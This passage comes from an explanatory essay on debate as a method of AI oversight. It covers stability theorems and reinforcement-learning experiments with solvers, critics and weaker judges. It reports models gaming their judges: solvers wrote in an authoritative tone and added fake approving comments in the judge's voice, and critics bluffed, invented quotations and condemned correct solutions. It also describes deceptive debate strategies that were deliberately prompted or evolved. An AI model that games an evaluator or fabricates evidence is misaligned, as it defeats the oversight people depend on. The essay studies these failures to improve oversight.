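The 0.1 in this example shrinks as the argument gets longer. With 1,000 necessary steps, Bob could reject a sound argument by doubting each step by only 0.1%, and exposing him would gain Alice only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, for any small probability ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

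An argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, since doubts of 10% about each step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. Arguments from many pieces of evidence can have a lower ρ. If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, about 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob would have to put the chance of error for each of the 400 at about 25% before he could reject the conclusion outright, so ρ is about 4. It would still be about 4 with 6,000 studies in the same proportions, whereas it grows with the number of steps when every step is necessary.

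If a debate goes through d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

With five rounds, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. A payoff this small is hard to distinguish from training noise, and the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. Splitting a long proof into halves doesn't avoid the problem. If both halves are necessary, ρ is only 2, but a proof of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of halving, so the guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048.

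If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, Bob can defeat them, and the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward doesn't depend on stability, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. For mathematics, where arguments often depend on every step, they suggest having Alice write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and reserving prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

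The original version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

### What the estimator needs

Bob may also need a lot of computation for the guarantee to hold. With q subclaims in each split, the amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. He also needs more precise estimates as Alice's guaranteed payoff gets smaller. The proof shows that good enough estimates exist, but it constructs them with a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the right answers at every stage. Training would have to find the estimates another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that he can keep up with her. They leave experiments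 with language models to future work.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists open problems with the earlier version, and several still apply. One is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that no specialist had checked, calculates that if the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. This doesn't undermine the new theorem, because the revised definition of stability holds however the errors are correlated. But it means that a long list of studies may justify much less confidence than it seems to.

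UK AISI also asks whether a better protocol could bring back counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate leaves out. Bob expresses his doubts only as numbers and never has to state a refutation. The scoring can reward him for correctly doubting an argument, but it gives him no reason to learn to explain what is wrong with it.

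## What trained critics end up arguing

In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to give probabilities, but in an ordinary debate he has to put his objection into words, and the judge's reaction determines which objections he keeps making. If a judge regularly misses one kind of correct refutation, the update rule implies that a critic trained with that judge will seldom use it. In 2026, two groups published experiments in which they trained critics by reinforcement learning and read what the critics wrote. Neither group set out to test this prediction, but their findings mostly fit it.

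### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran the larger experiment at DeepMind. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The model playing Alice and Bob started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was worse at the problems than the model it was judging.

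The researchers compared three sources of reward for Alice:

| What decides Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading only her solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading her solution and Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| A program that knows the right answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak of the two methods that used a judge. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

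The difference after the peak was more important. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. On a real task, nobody has the right answers to show when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer. Training with Bob was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable and used only about half of each batch to train Alice's solutions.

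When Alice had no opponent, she learned to fool the judge. She wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts, and added comments written as if by the judge or by a Bob who approved of her work. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One printed solution from this training is for a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunchtime. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128, and the judge accepted this, but the right answer is 704. Alice had assumed that the ninth letter is always the first one typed after lunch. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the secretary may have typed it in the morning,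 or that it may arrive later in the afternoon.

With Bob as an opponent, Alice didn't develop the same tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### How well the judge judges

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula is

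MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects.

Suppose Alice gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A judge who rejects 15 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones has an MCC of 0.58. Now suppose Bob learns to intimidate this judge, who then rejects 22 of the wrong answers but also 40 of the right ones. The judge accepts fewer wrong answers, but the MCC falls to 0.31. The MCC falls whether Alice or Bob is fooling the judge, which is why the researchers defined reward hacking as a decline in MCC.

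But the MCC doesn't show which of them is doing it. Determining whether Bob is winning unfairly also requires the share of right answers that the judge rejects.

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him. This is good evidence that debate protected the verdicts, but weaker evidence about Bob's arguments, because a correct verdict counts the same whether he found a real error or made one up.

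### Critiques for a judge that can do the algebra

The researchers analysed Bob's critiques, partly with automated tools. Early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, even when his prompt told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. He ended up behaving the same way under a different prompt that told him never to suggest a solution was correct.

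This happens because confirming a correct solution will probably earn Bob no reward, while a quibble that gets one vote in eight earns him 0.125. Bob can therefore learn to quibble instead of honestly conceding, even if the quibble nearly always loses.

Kenton and colleagues describe two main kinds of critique late in training. In one, Bob pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, and the judge found these critiques convincing. In the other, he complained that the problem was ambiguous, for example about whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints won a few votes but seldom a majority.

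A complaint about a skipped step can be true without showing that the answer is wrong, because correct solutions skip steps too. The complaint helps if the solver leaves more gaps when wrong, and it may push the solver to write out more of the work, which makes errors easier to spot. But a critic can make the complaint without having found an error, and a critic rewarded for it may learn to look for gaps in the writing instead of mistakes in the mathematics.

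Bob still sometimes refuted the central claim of a wrong answer. In the debate about the smallest possible product, described earlier, he said that an equation had only one real root at the minimum Alice had claimed, when she needed three. Bob could leave out the proof because this judge was able to work it out. The equation could have three real roots there only if they were all equal, which would make their sum 3, but Alice's value was about 3.62.

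In another printed debate, Bob attacked a correct solution. Alice had found two values of x that make three expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Bob said she had contradicted herself in using the rule for such sequences. The judge went through her algebra, found no contradiction and ruled for her. One of her values gives the terms −2, 0 and 0, which some textbooks wouldn't count as a geometric sequence. That might have been a better argument for Bob, but he didn't mention it.

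Bob seems to have settled on these strategies quite early. The researchers played versions of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Newer versions of Bob did better than older ones only during roughly the first 25% of training, while Alice kept improving until about 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through old strategies.

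### Critiques for a judge that can't

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

After training, Bob relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. He delivered them with heavy emphasis, and they easily swayed the judge. Almost all of his valid critiques pointed out things Alice had copied incorrectly.

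This is nearly a direct observation of a judge's blind spot causing a gap in what the critic argues. The two experiments used the same starting model, type of problem and reward rule, and differed only in the judge. When the judge could reason at length, some of Bob's valid critiques pointed out unjustified claims and deeper errors like the one about the missing roots. When it couldn't, almost all of his valid critiques were ones a reader can confirm by comparing two lines of text.

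Bob must still have had other errors to report. Even with the stronger judge, Alice got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong at her best, and she did worse with the weakened judge and a single critique. Each wrong answer contains at least one error, and in contest mathematics these errors are very unlikely to be nearly all copying mistakes. Bob must therefore often have said something false about a solution that contained a real error.

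Nobody counted the errors Bob didn't mention, and Kenton and colleagues don't report how many critiques were valid or how the numbers changed during training. Bob may have made mathematical refutations at first and dropped them as they lost, as we would expect from the update rule, or he may never have learned to make them well with this judge. Alice was also learning from the weakened judge, so the mix of errors in her solutions may have changed too.

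Some errors may have gone unmentioned because Bob couldn't detect them. A comment under *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors. This is possible here, since both DeepMind models belong to the Gemini family. But that was true in both experiments, so it can't easily explain why Bob's critiques were so different with the weakened judge.

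The transcription critiques may have survived because the weakened judge could check them against the text. But the same check would have caught Bob's invented quotations, and this judge often missed them. Perhaps it hardly checked, and accusing Alice of misreading the problem tended to win whether or not the accusation was true. Under either explanation, the judge wasn't rewarding refutations that needed mathematics, but under the second, when a surviving critique was true, that was partly luck.

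Another experiment supports the idea that the judge determines which habits last. The researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, but training soon undid this because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. They also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. At first he was vague and missed blatant errors, sometimes accepting plainly wrong mathematics. Later he claimed to find arithmetic errors and other flaws that didn't exist, and training didn't correct this because the judge kept accepting his claims.

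Even then, Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without these instructions, although the judge's verdicts were worse. This supports the DeepMind team's view that what Bob says matters much less than what Alice learns. But these were instructions in a prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

### Giving Alice a reply

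Bob's bluffs worked partly because Alice had no chance to answer them. When Kenton and colleagues let Alice add a short rebuttal after the critique, the weakened judge's MCC held up better than with the critique alone. It held up worst when the judge read only Alice's solution. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, the rebuttal made no difference, because that judge was already holding up well.

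In one of these debates, Alice had correctly solved a problem about two numbers for which x^y = y^x. Bob asked the judge to look very carefully at her derivative but didn't name a mistake, a tactic one of his prompts recommended for when he couldn't find an error. Alice answered that her derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for her.

The rebuttal improved Alice's first solution and led the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics. Bob's critiques were much the same as before, and Alice's replies also became emphatic and accusatory. A reply can reduce the reward for bluffing without increasing the reward for a correct but difficult refutation. Kenton and colleagues treat the result as tentatively encouraging but say that neither debater behaved as they had hoped.

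### Why the critiques had to be short

All of these results depend on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. Bob could reason privately at any length, but lost reward in proportion to how far the critique ran over 50, 100 or 150 words.

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. With a limit of 150 words, Bob was more aggressive than with shorter limits and occasionally dominated the debates, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. They think that without some restriction on the players, hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models.

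The 100-word limit also makes it harder for Bob to win with some correct refutations. If an error is subtle, he may need several steps to show why it is an error. He may have room only to assert it, leaving the judge to work out the rest. The stronger judge could do this for the equation with one real root, but a weaker judge would have needed Bob to write out the proof. So the limit does the most harm when the judge is weak, which is also when a long critique is most likely to mislead it.

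Kenton and colleagues worry that the word limit blocks substantive critiques and lets subtle flaws through. Their runs give little sign of this so far, since training went similarly and reached similar peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. A longer limit should have helped if many useful refutations needed more words. But there was only one main run at each length, and Bob may have used the extra words for emphasis. These runs also can't show what an honest critic could have done with 1,000 words.

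### Critics that attack everything

In the other training experiment, the critic dominated the debate more completely. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in a standard collection of competition mathematics. As in the DeepMind experiment, the same model proposed solutions and criticised them. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or another copy of Qwen. Some debates ended after the critique, while others continued with a reply from the proposer and a final speech from the critic.

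The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weaker judge, it ended up between that of a proposer trained on the judge's assessments without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods differed little because this judge was nearly perfect at the start.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdicts and the right answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the Qwen judge. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, typically as incomplete or short of a full proof, even when nothing was wrong with it. In the longer debates, the critic often agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in the final speech,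 when the proposer could no longer answer.

The proposer could keep improving even though the judge rejected so many right answers, because right answers only have to win more often than wrong ones. In a made-up example, suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns its harsh style, the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 15, but the proposer is still rewarded more often for right answers.

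The same numbers show that correct refutations would add little to such a critic's win rate, even if the judge can recognise them. The critic already wins 95% of the debates about wrong answers by being harsh, so finding the actual error could raise that rate by 5 points at most. The harsh style also wins most of the debates in which there is no error to find.

General attacks are probably also easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues found a related effect when they trained Alice, without a critic, on only a fifth of their problems. What she learned about persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematics she could learn from the right answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. The same reasoning should apply to Bob, since an intimidating tone can work against any solution and a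 counterexample refutes only one claim.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic gains only by getting the solution rejected, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They haven't shown that either would work, and they suspect that blocking one trick may lead the critic to another.

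The DeepMind critic had the same incentive and also spoke last in the main experiment, but it didn't overwhelm the stronger judge in this way, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens in a turn, several times DeepMind's longest limit, which may have mattered most. The judges and problems also differed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and a critic that sees mostly correct solutions gets little practice at finding real errors. Both groups tried more than one judge, and DeepMind tried several word limits, but neither tested which difference between the two experiments matters most. The published curves from Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed.

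The critic may not need training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training on ten programming problems by sampling up to 20 responses and picking those that did best with the judge. When they selected the proposer's answers this way without a critic, the judge accepted more answers but fewer were right. Adding a critic fixed this. Selecting the critic's responses as well improved accuracy only slightly, and the gains weren't statistically significant.

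Developers could avoid the problem by leaving the critic untrained, if it is good enough that way, since it would keep the refutations it started with. But selecting among samples can only find arguments that a model already makes fairly often, and ten problems are too few to settle this. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, using frozen critics worked no better than using none, and the researchers concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

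### Counting the refutations that are missing

None of these experiments measured which refutations the critics had stopped making. Measuring this would require labeling the errors in each solution by type and counting how often the critics point out each type.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small study without critics, tried the labelling part by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with eight judges. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply. The study couldn't establish whether the speed at which judges are fooled depends on their own ability or on the capability gap between them and the model being trained.

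For each of three judges of increasing size, Wang examined 40 wrong answers that had fooled the judge, and found arithmetic slips in 10, 12 and 9 of them. In one case, the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the largest judge accepted it. If weak judges mainly failed to spot arithmetic errors, the smallest should have accepted clearly more of these slips than the others, but it didn't. The evidence is limited, because the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, each pairing had two to four runs, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning. An AI agent also ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript, though Wang says he checked the results. But the study shows that sorting errors by type is feasible.

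The same method could reveal gaps in a critic's arguments. An experimenter would collect wrong solutions and label the error that makes each final answer wrong, perhaps as a copying mistake, a missing case or a false theorem. Critics from before and after training would then criticise the same solutions, so that changes in Alice's errors couldn't affect the comparison. For each type of error, the experimenter would count how often each critic names the real mistake. The judge would also read a correct refutation of each error, written by a person, to show whether it would have rewarded a critic for giving one.

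With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Error in the solution | A correct refutation wins | Bob names it before training | Bob names it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying mistake | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Missing case | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| False theorem | 75% | 3% | 3% |

Bob has almost stopped pointing out missing cases, as we would expect if the judge were the cause, since it rarely rewards those refutations. Bob also hardly ever points out false theorems, but he rarely did so before training, and this judge would reward him for it. A more receptive judge wouldn't help him point out more false theorems, because he has to find the error first.

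Bob's private reasoning, which researchers can see but the judge can't, could help separate these explanations. If he notices the missing case in private and then writes about something else, he can still find the error but no longer reports it. If he doesn't mention it in private either, he may have stopped looking, or may never have been able to find it. Bob can probably notice that something is wrong, since he learned to classify solutions when the DeepMind team rewarded him for it, but naming the error is harder.

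The count would need many critiques of each solution. If Bob names an error once in 100 attempts, a set of eight critiques has only about an 8% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 300 critiques. The experimenter should also include correct solutions, because otherwise a critic who always complains of a missing case would score perfectly on solutions that do omit a case.

To check that the judge caused the gap, the experimenter could train two copies of the same critic on the same fixed solutions, one with this judge and one with a judge who understands missing cases. If only the copy trained with the first judge stops pointing out missing cases, neither the difficulty of the errors nor reinforcement learning in general can explain the difference.

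## Whether training makes correct refutations persuasive or drops them

A lay judge can't confirm the theorem that refutes Alice's claim about primes, but can check that n = 41 gives 41 × 43. If Bob keeps losing with the theorem, he might learn to give this example instead. Or he might drop correct refutations and learn to give the false factorisation or call her argument incomplete. People who study debate training have reasons to expect either outcome.

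According to the rewording view, a debater whose correct refutation fails will learn to explain it better, so training for persuasion favours the truth. Irving and colleagues made an early form of this argument in their case for self-play, where each side has to improve as the other does. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, add that a debater can't convince a sceptical judge just by stating an answer, but has to build arguments, anticipate objections and adapt its explanations.

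On the switching view, Bob will usually find it easier to learn a different argument. To reword the theorem, he has to find a version that this judge can follow and that fits the word limit, but he can call a solution incomplete without doing either. Kenton and colleagues write that convincing a judge of the truth about a flawed solution appears considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. In their post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. They hope debate can prevent this exploitation, though in their experiments it also needed a word limit.

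The two views predict different changes over training:

| What to measure | Rewording view | Switching view |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | Rises as the debaters get more persuasive | May rise at first, then stalls or falls |
| Refutations in the transcripts | Debaters name the same errors in forms the judge can check | Debaters name fewer real errors and make more stock accusations |
| Advantage of the honest side | Grows, because skill helps most when there is a real error to show | Shrinks, because the same tricks work for both sides |

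Judge accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the least informative about refutations. It can rise because honest debaters find better direct evidence, even if they refute nothing. When experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, it also equals the honest side's win rate, since the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins.

With a generator and a critic, the honest side's advantage needs a separate measure, such as how much more often Bob wins against wrong answers than against right ones. In the earlier example, this gap was 20 points when the judge knew number theory and zero with the lay judge.

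### Debates about a hidden text

Most of the evidence for the rewording view comes from debates in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used short stories that the judge could see only through quotations, as in the New York debates.

Khan and colleagues used two methods to make debaters more persuasive without training their weights. With best-of-N sampling, a debater wrote several versions of a speech, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. Critique and refinement was close to a direct attempt at rewording, because another model that had read the story commented on a draft and the debater then rewrote it.

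The comparison covered 23 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude and Mixtral families. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Greater skill also helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than the wrong one. Both results fit the rewording view. But when judges heard from a single adviser with no opponent, more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

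However, the sampling method didn't select directly for good refutations. The stand-in judge scored each speech beside a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong," so the method couldn't favour the speech that would hold up best against what the opponent actually said next.

In its 2023 debate project, Anthropic planned to train the weights of both the judge and the debaters, using questions whose answers the experimenters knew. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this early work didn't show a significant increase in judge accuracy.

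Arnesen and colleagues then tried again with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, and training made the speech with the higher expected verdict more likely. The researchers also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts. Before that training, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, even though the adviser was right only half the time. A coauthor of the study says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in the earlier work sided with a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

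Training the debaters raised judge accuracy, the share of debates the honest side wins, by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the advisers produced no such gain. This is good evidence that training on verdicts alone, without the right answers, can help honest debaters more than dishonest ones.

The evidence that refutations caused the gain is weaker. In one comparison, called double consultancy, the judge read a case for each answer, but the two advisers couldn't see or reply to each other's speeches. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single adviser, so most of debate's advantage seems to come from the judge hearing both sides. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill only in real debates, which could be due to refutation. But the advisers had also been trained differently, to argue alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refutation.

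The printed example shows that a refutation's form can reveal little about whether it is correct. Two copies of the fully trained model debated why a family in a story was travelling. One said that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise planets, and the other said that they wanted to make money. Each quoted a character in support. In their second speeches, both debaters described the other's case as "based on a misinterpretation" of that character's words. One of them was defending the wrong answer, so after training both sides could still make the same stock accusation, and a judge could tell them apart only by the quotations.

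Quotations are unusually easy to check in these experiments, because software compares them with the story and marks the real ones. If a passage in the story contradicts the opponent, an honest debater can quote it and the judge can trust that it exists. A similar tool would have caught the DeepMind critic inventing quotations from Alice's solution. But such software can't check whether a step in a mathematical argument is sound, or whether a real quotation supports the conclusion.

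Debates without a hidden text are therefore a harder test for the rewording view. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate against a single adviser and against a judge who answered alone, again using weaker models to judge stronger ones. They describe their results for judges who could see everything the debaters saw as more mixed than those of Khan and colleagues.

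### Belief and deception

The rewording view would have more support if models argued better for what they believed, even with no passage to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and contested questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same across paraphrases. The models then debated each other, sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

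Carro and colleagues found that all four models in their study did better when they argued for what they believed. They measured performance with Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. They take the result as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the judge already shared many of the debaters' views. On any given question, Haiku tended to pick the same side whoever was arguing, with agreement of about 85% in debates. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. If language models mostly agree about these dilemmas, a model that argues for its own view is usually arguing for the judge's view too.

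A second result fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more, yet the side making them did worse in the debates. This is a problem for the rewording view, because it suggests that a debater can make a refutation clearer and better supported without winning more verdicts. However, GPT-5 did not judge the debates, and it read single arguments rather than whole debates, so the two judges may just differ in what they reward.

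Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told a model that the judge was a person with opposing views, and let it choose a side. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. These models had no debate training, so they could already switch to a more welcome answer before any reward encouraged it.

None of this involves truth directly, because the questions have no agreed answers. A debater who sincerely believes something false should get the same boost from that belief, so an honest opponent would have no advantage.

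Reedi and colleagues tested deception more directly by evolving debate strategies. Each strategy was a short instruction to the debater, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You invent data". They began with 35 instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters used these instructions to compete in debates about hidden stories. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the worst half of each family, and a model wrote new variants of the rest. This continued for 20 generations.

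In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and ten questions, strategies with higher Elo ratings also produced more accurate verdicts on new questions when both debaters used them, with a correlation of 0.892. This is weaker evidence that persuasive strategies help judges reach the truth than the correlation suggests, because the comparison included a family of deliberately inept strategies, from which the researchers dropped the best performers instead of the worst. Strategies that make debaters incoherent will lose tournaments and also leave the judge guessing, and this alone can produce a high correlation. The correlation among the strongest strategies would be more useful.

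The paper's main result has a similar problem. Reedi and colleagues also evolved strategies to help the judge reach the right answer rather than to win. The drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller for the strategies evolved to win. But those strategies often had lower accuracy on the training questions, which left less room for a drop. Accuracy on new questions is the more relevant comparison, and there they frequently did as well or better, although some test sets had as few as three questions.

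In one published run, the logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The reversal could be chance, since it covers only two generations of one run. Still, the switching view predicts this kind of late reversal. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone because doing so can encourage deception.

Their method also selected strategies only within each family, so the deceptive ones could win more debates without replacing the logical ones. In ordinary debate training, all of Bob's possible critiques share one probability distribution, so rewarding a successful lie makes his other critiques less likely.

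### Rewarding a critic for true verdicts

In all these experiments, it is hard to separate a debater's knowledge from its ability to persuade a judge. The DeepMind experiments that trained Bob with the right answers come closer. Kenton and colleagues ran them because Bob's reward had stopped rising fairly early in their main experiment and they wanted to know whether Bob could do better.

Bob was trained with two different rewards while Alice's model stayed fixed. In B-judge, Bob replaced the judge and earned reward when his assessment of Alice's solution was correct. In B-convince, the usual frozen judge read what Bob wrote, and he earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong.

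In ordinary debate training, Bob gains by persuading the judge to reject a correct solution. B-convince removes this conflict between winning and being right, because Bob would lose by doing so. If pressure to persuade leads critics to word true objections better, the effect should be clearer under B-convince than in self-play.

Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on held-out problems, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a noisy or stubborn judge was the cause, but leave this question to future work.

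This is the best available evidence against a strong form of the rewording view, since Bob could often tell when Alice was wrong and had a strong incentive to say so. But his reward was increasing, so it doesn't show that he would always have failed.

The increase may not have come from correct refutations, either. B-convince rewards true verdicts even when the arguments for them are false, so an invented misquotation that leads the judge to reject a wrong answer earns the same reward as naming the error. Kenton and colleagues didn't analyse the critiques from these runs in detail, so nobody knows which kind of argument became more common.

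More votes would help if the judge were merely noisy, but not if it gives Bob nearly the same reward whatever he writes.

Part of the slowness could come from how seldom Bob's critique changes the verdict, even with a judge who is fairly open to argument. Suppose that out of 100 solutions, the judge would be right about 80 without Bob's help and would wrongly accept the other 20. Bob can only make a difference on those 20. If naming the error would correct five of those verdicts and a vague critique would correct two, the average rewards would be 0.85 and 0.82. Under the update rule used earlier, with a step size of 1, he would need about 23 steps to double his odds of naming the error rather than being vague. In B-judge, a correct classification earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the odds of classifying correctly would more than double in a single step.

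The test with human-written refutations, described in the previous section, could also show whether correct refutations fail because of Bob or the judge. If the judge accepts the human-written refutations where Bob's failed, there is a persuasive wording that Bob hasn't found. If the judge still rules for Alice, Bob probably can't win those debates by rewording.

Gould and colleagues searched for better critiques without training. They sampled 50 critiques of each proposed solution, then estimated what would happen if the critic always generated ten and used the one that did best with the judge. Their main tests covered 28 questions, including programming problems, formal proofs and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The critic was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judge was a smaller Qwen model.

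Choosing the most persuasive critiques made almost no difference to the accuracy of the solutions that won. We would expect this if persuasive wording hurts right and wrong solutions about equally. A critic can lower every solution's score without changing which one scores highest, and only the ranking affects which one the proposer uses. On the programming problems, selecting critiques had a noisy or slightly negative effect when the proposer couldn't reply. With replies, it seemed to help a little, but the gain was within the margin of error.

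Gould and colleagues don't consider this conclusive. Their questions may have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference, and they may not have selected the proposer's solutions strongly enough to expose weaknesses in an ordinary critic. The method also can't detect a habit that spreads from one question to another during training, such as a tone that intimidates the judge on every problem.

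A correct refutation can fail because of what the critic said before it. When the critic's private reasoning was turned off to save money, the critic would announce a flaw, find that it wasn't one, and try again until it found a real error. By then, the judge had seen several false alarms and was very suspicious. A critic that could reason privately first would give the same refutation without the false alarms, so in this case the refutation could easily be presented better.

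### When a better wording can win

The number example shows how the same training rule can produce either outcome. Suppose Bob begins by giving the false factorisation in 30% of his critiques and conceding in 10%. In nearly all the rest he cites the theorem, which wins 35% of the time, but occasionally he works out n = 41 instead. With a step size of 1, these invented win rates lead to very different results:

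| Situation | n = 41 wins | Factorisation wins | n = 41 at the start | After 20 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge checks the multiplication | 80% | 55% | 1% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| Bob hardly ever thinks of n = 41 | 80% | 55% | 0.01% | 4.6% | 99.9% |
| The judge doesn't check it | 50% | 55% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| The judge accepts almost any accusation | 80% | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

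The theorem itself nearly disappears in every case. In the top row, Bob replaces it with a version the judge can check, as the rewording view predicts. The new version overtakes the false factorisation after 14 steps.

For this to happen, a persuasive wording has to exist and Bob has to produce it often enough for training to reward it. The second row should work in theory, but if training samples eight critiques at a time, only about one group in 1,250 would include n = 41 at the start. Bob could settle on the factorisation before the better argument ever earns a reward. Developers could improve his chances by first showing him examples, as Arnesen and colleagues did with transcripts of human debates, or by having another model suggest revisions, as Khan and colleagues did.

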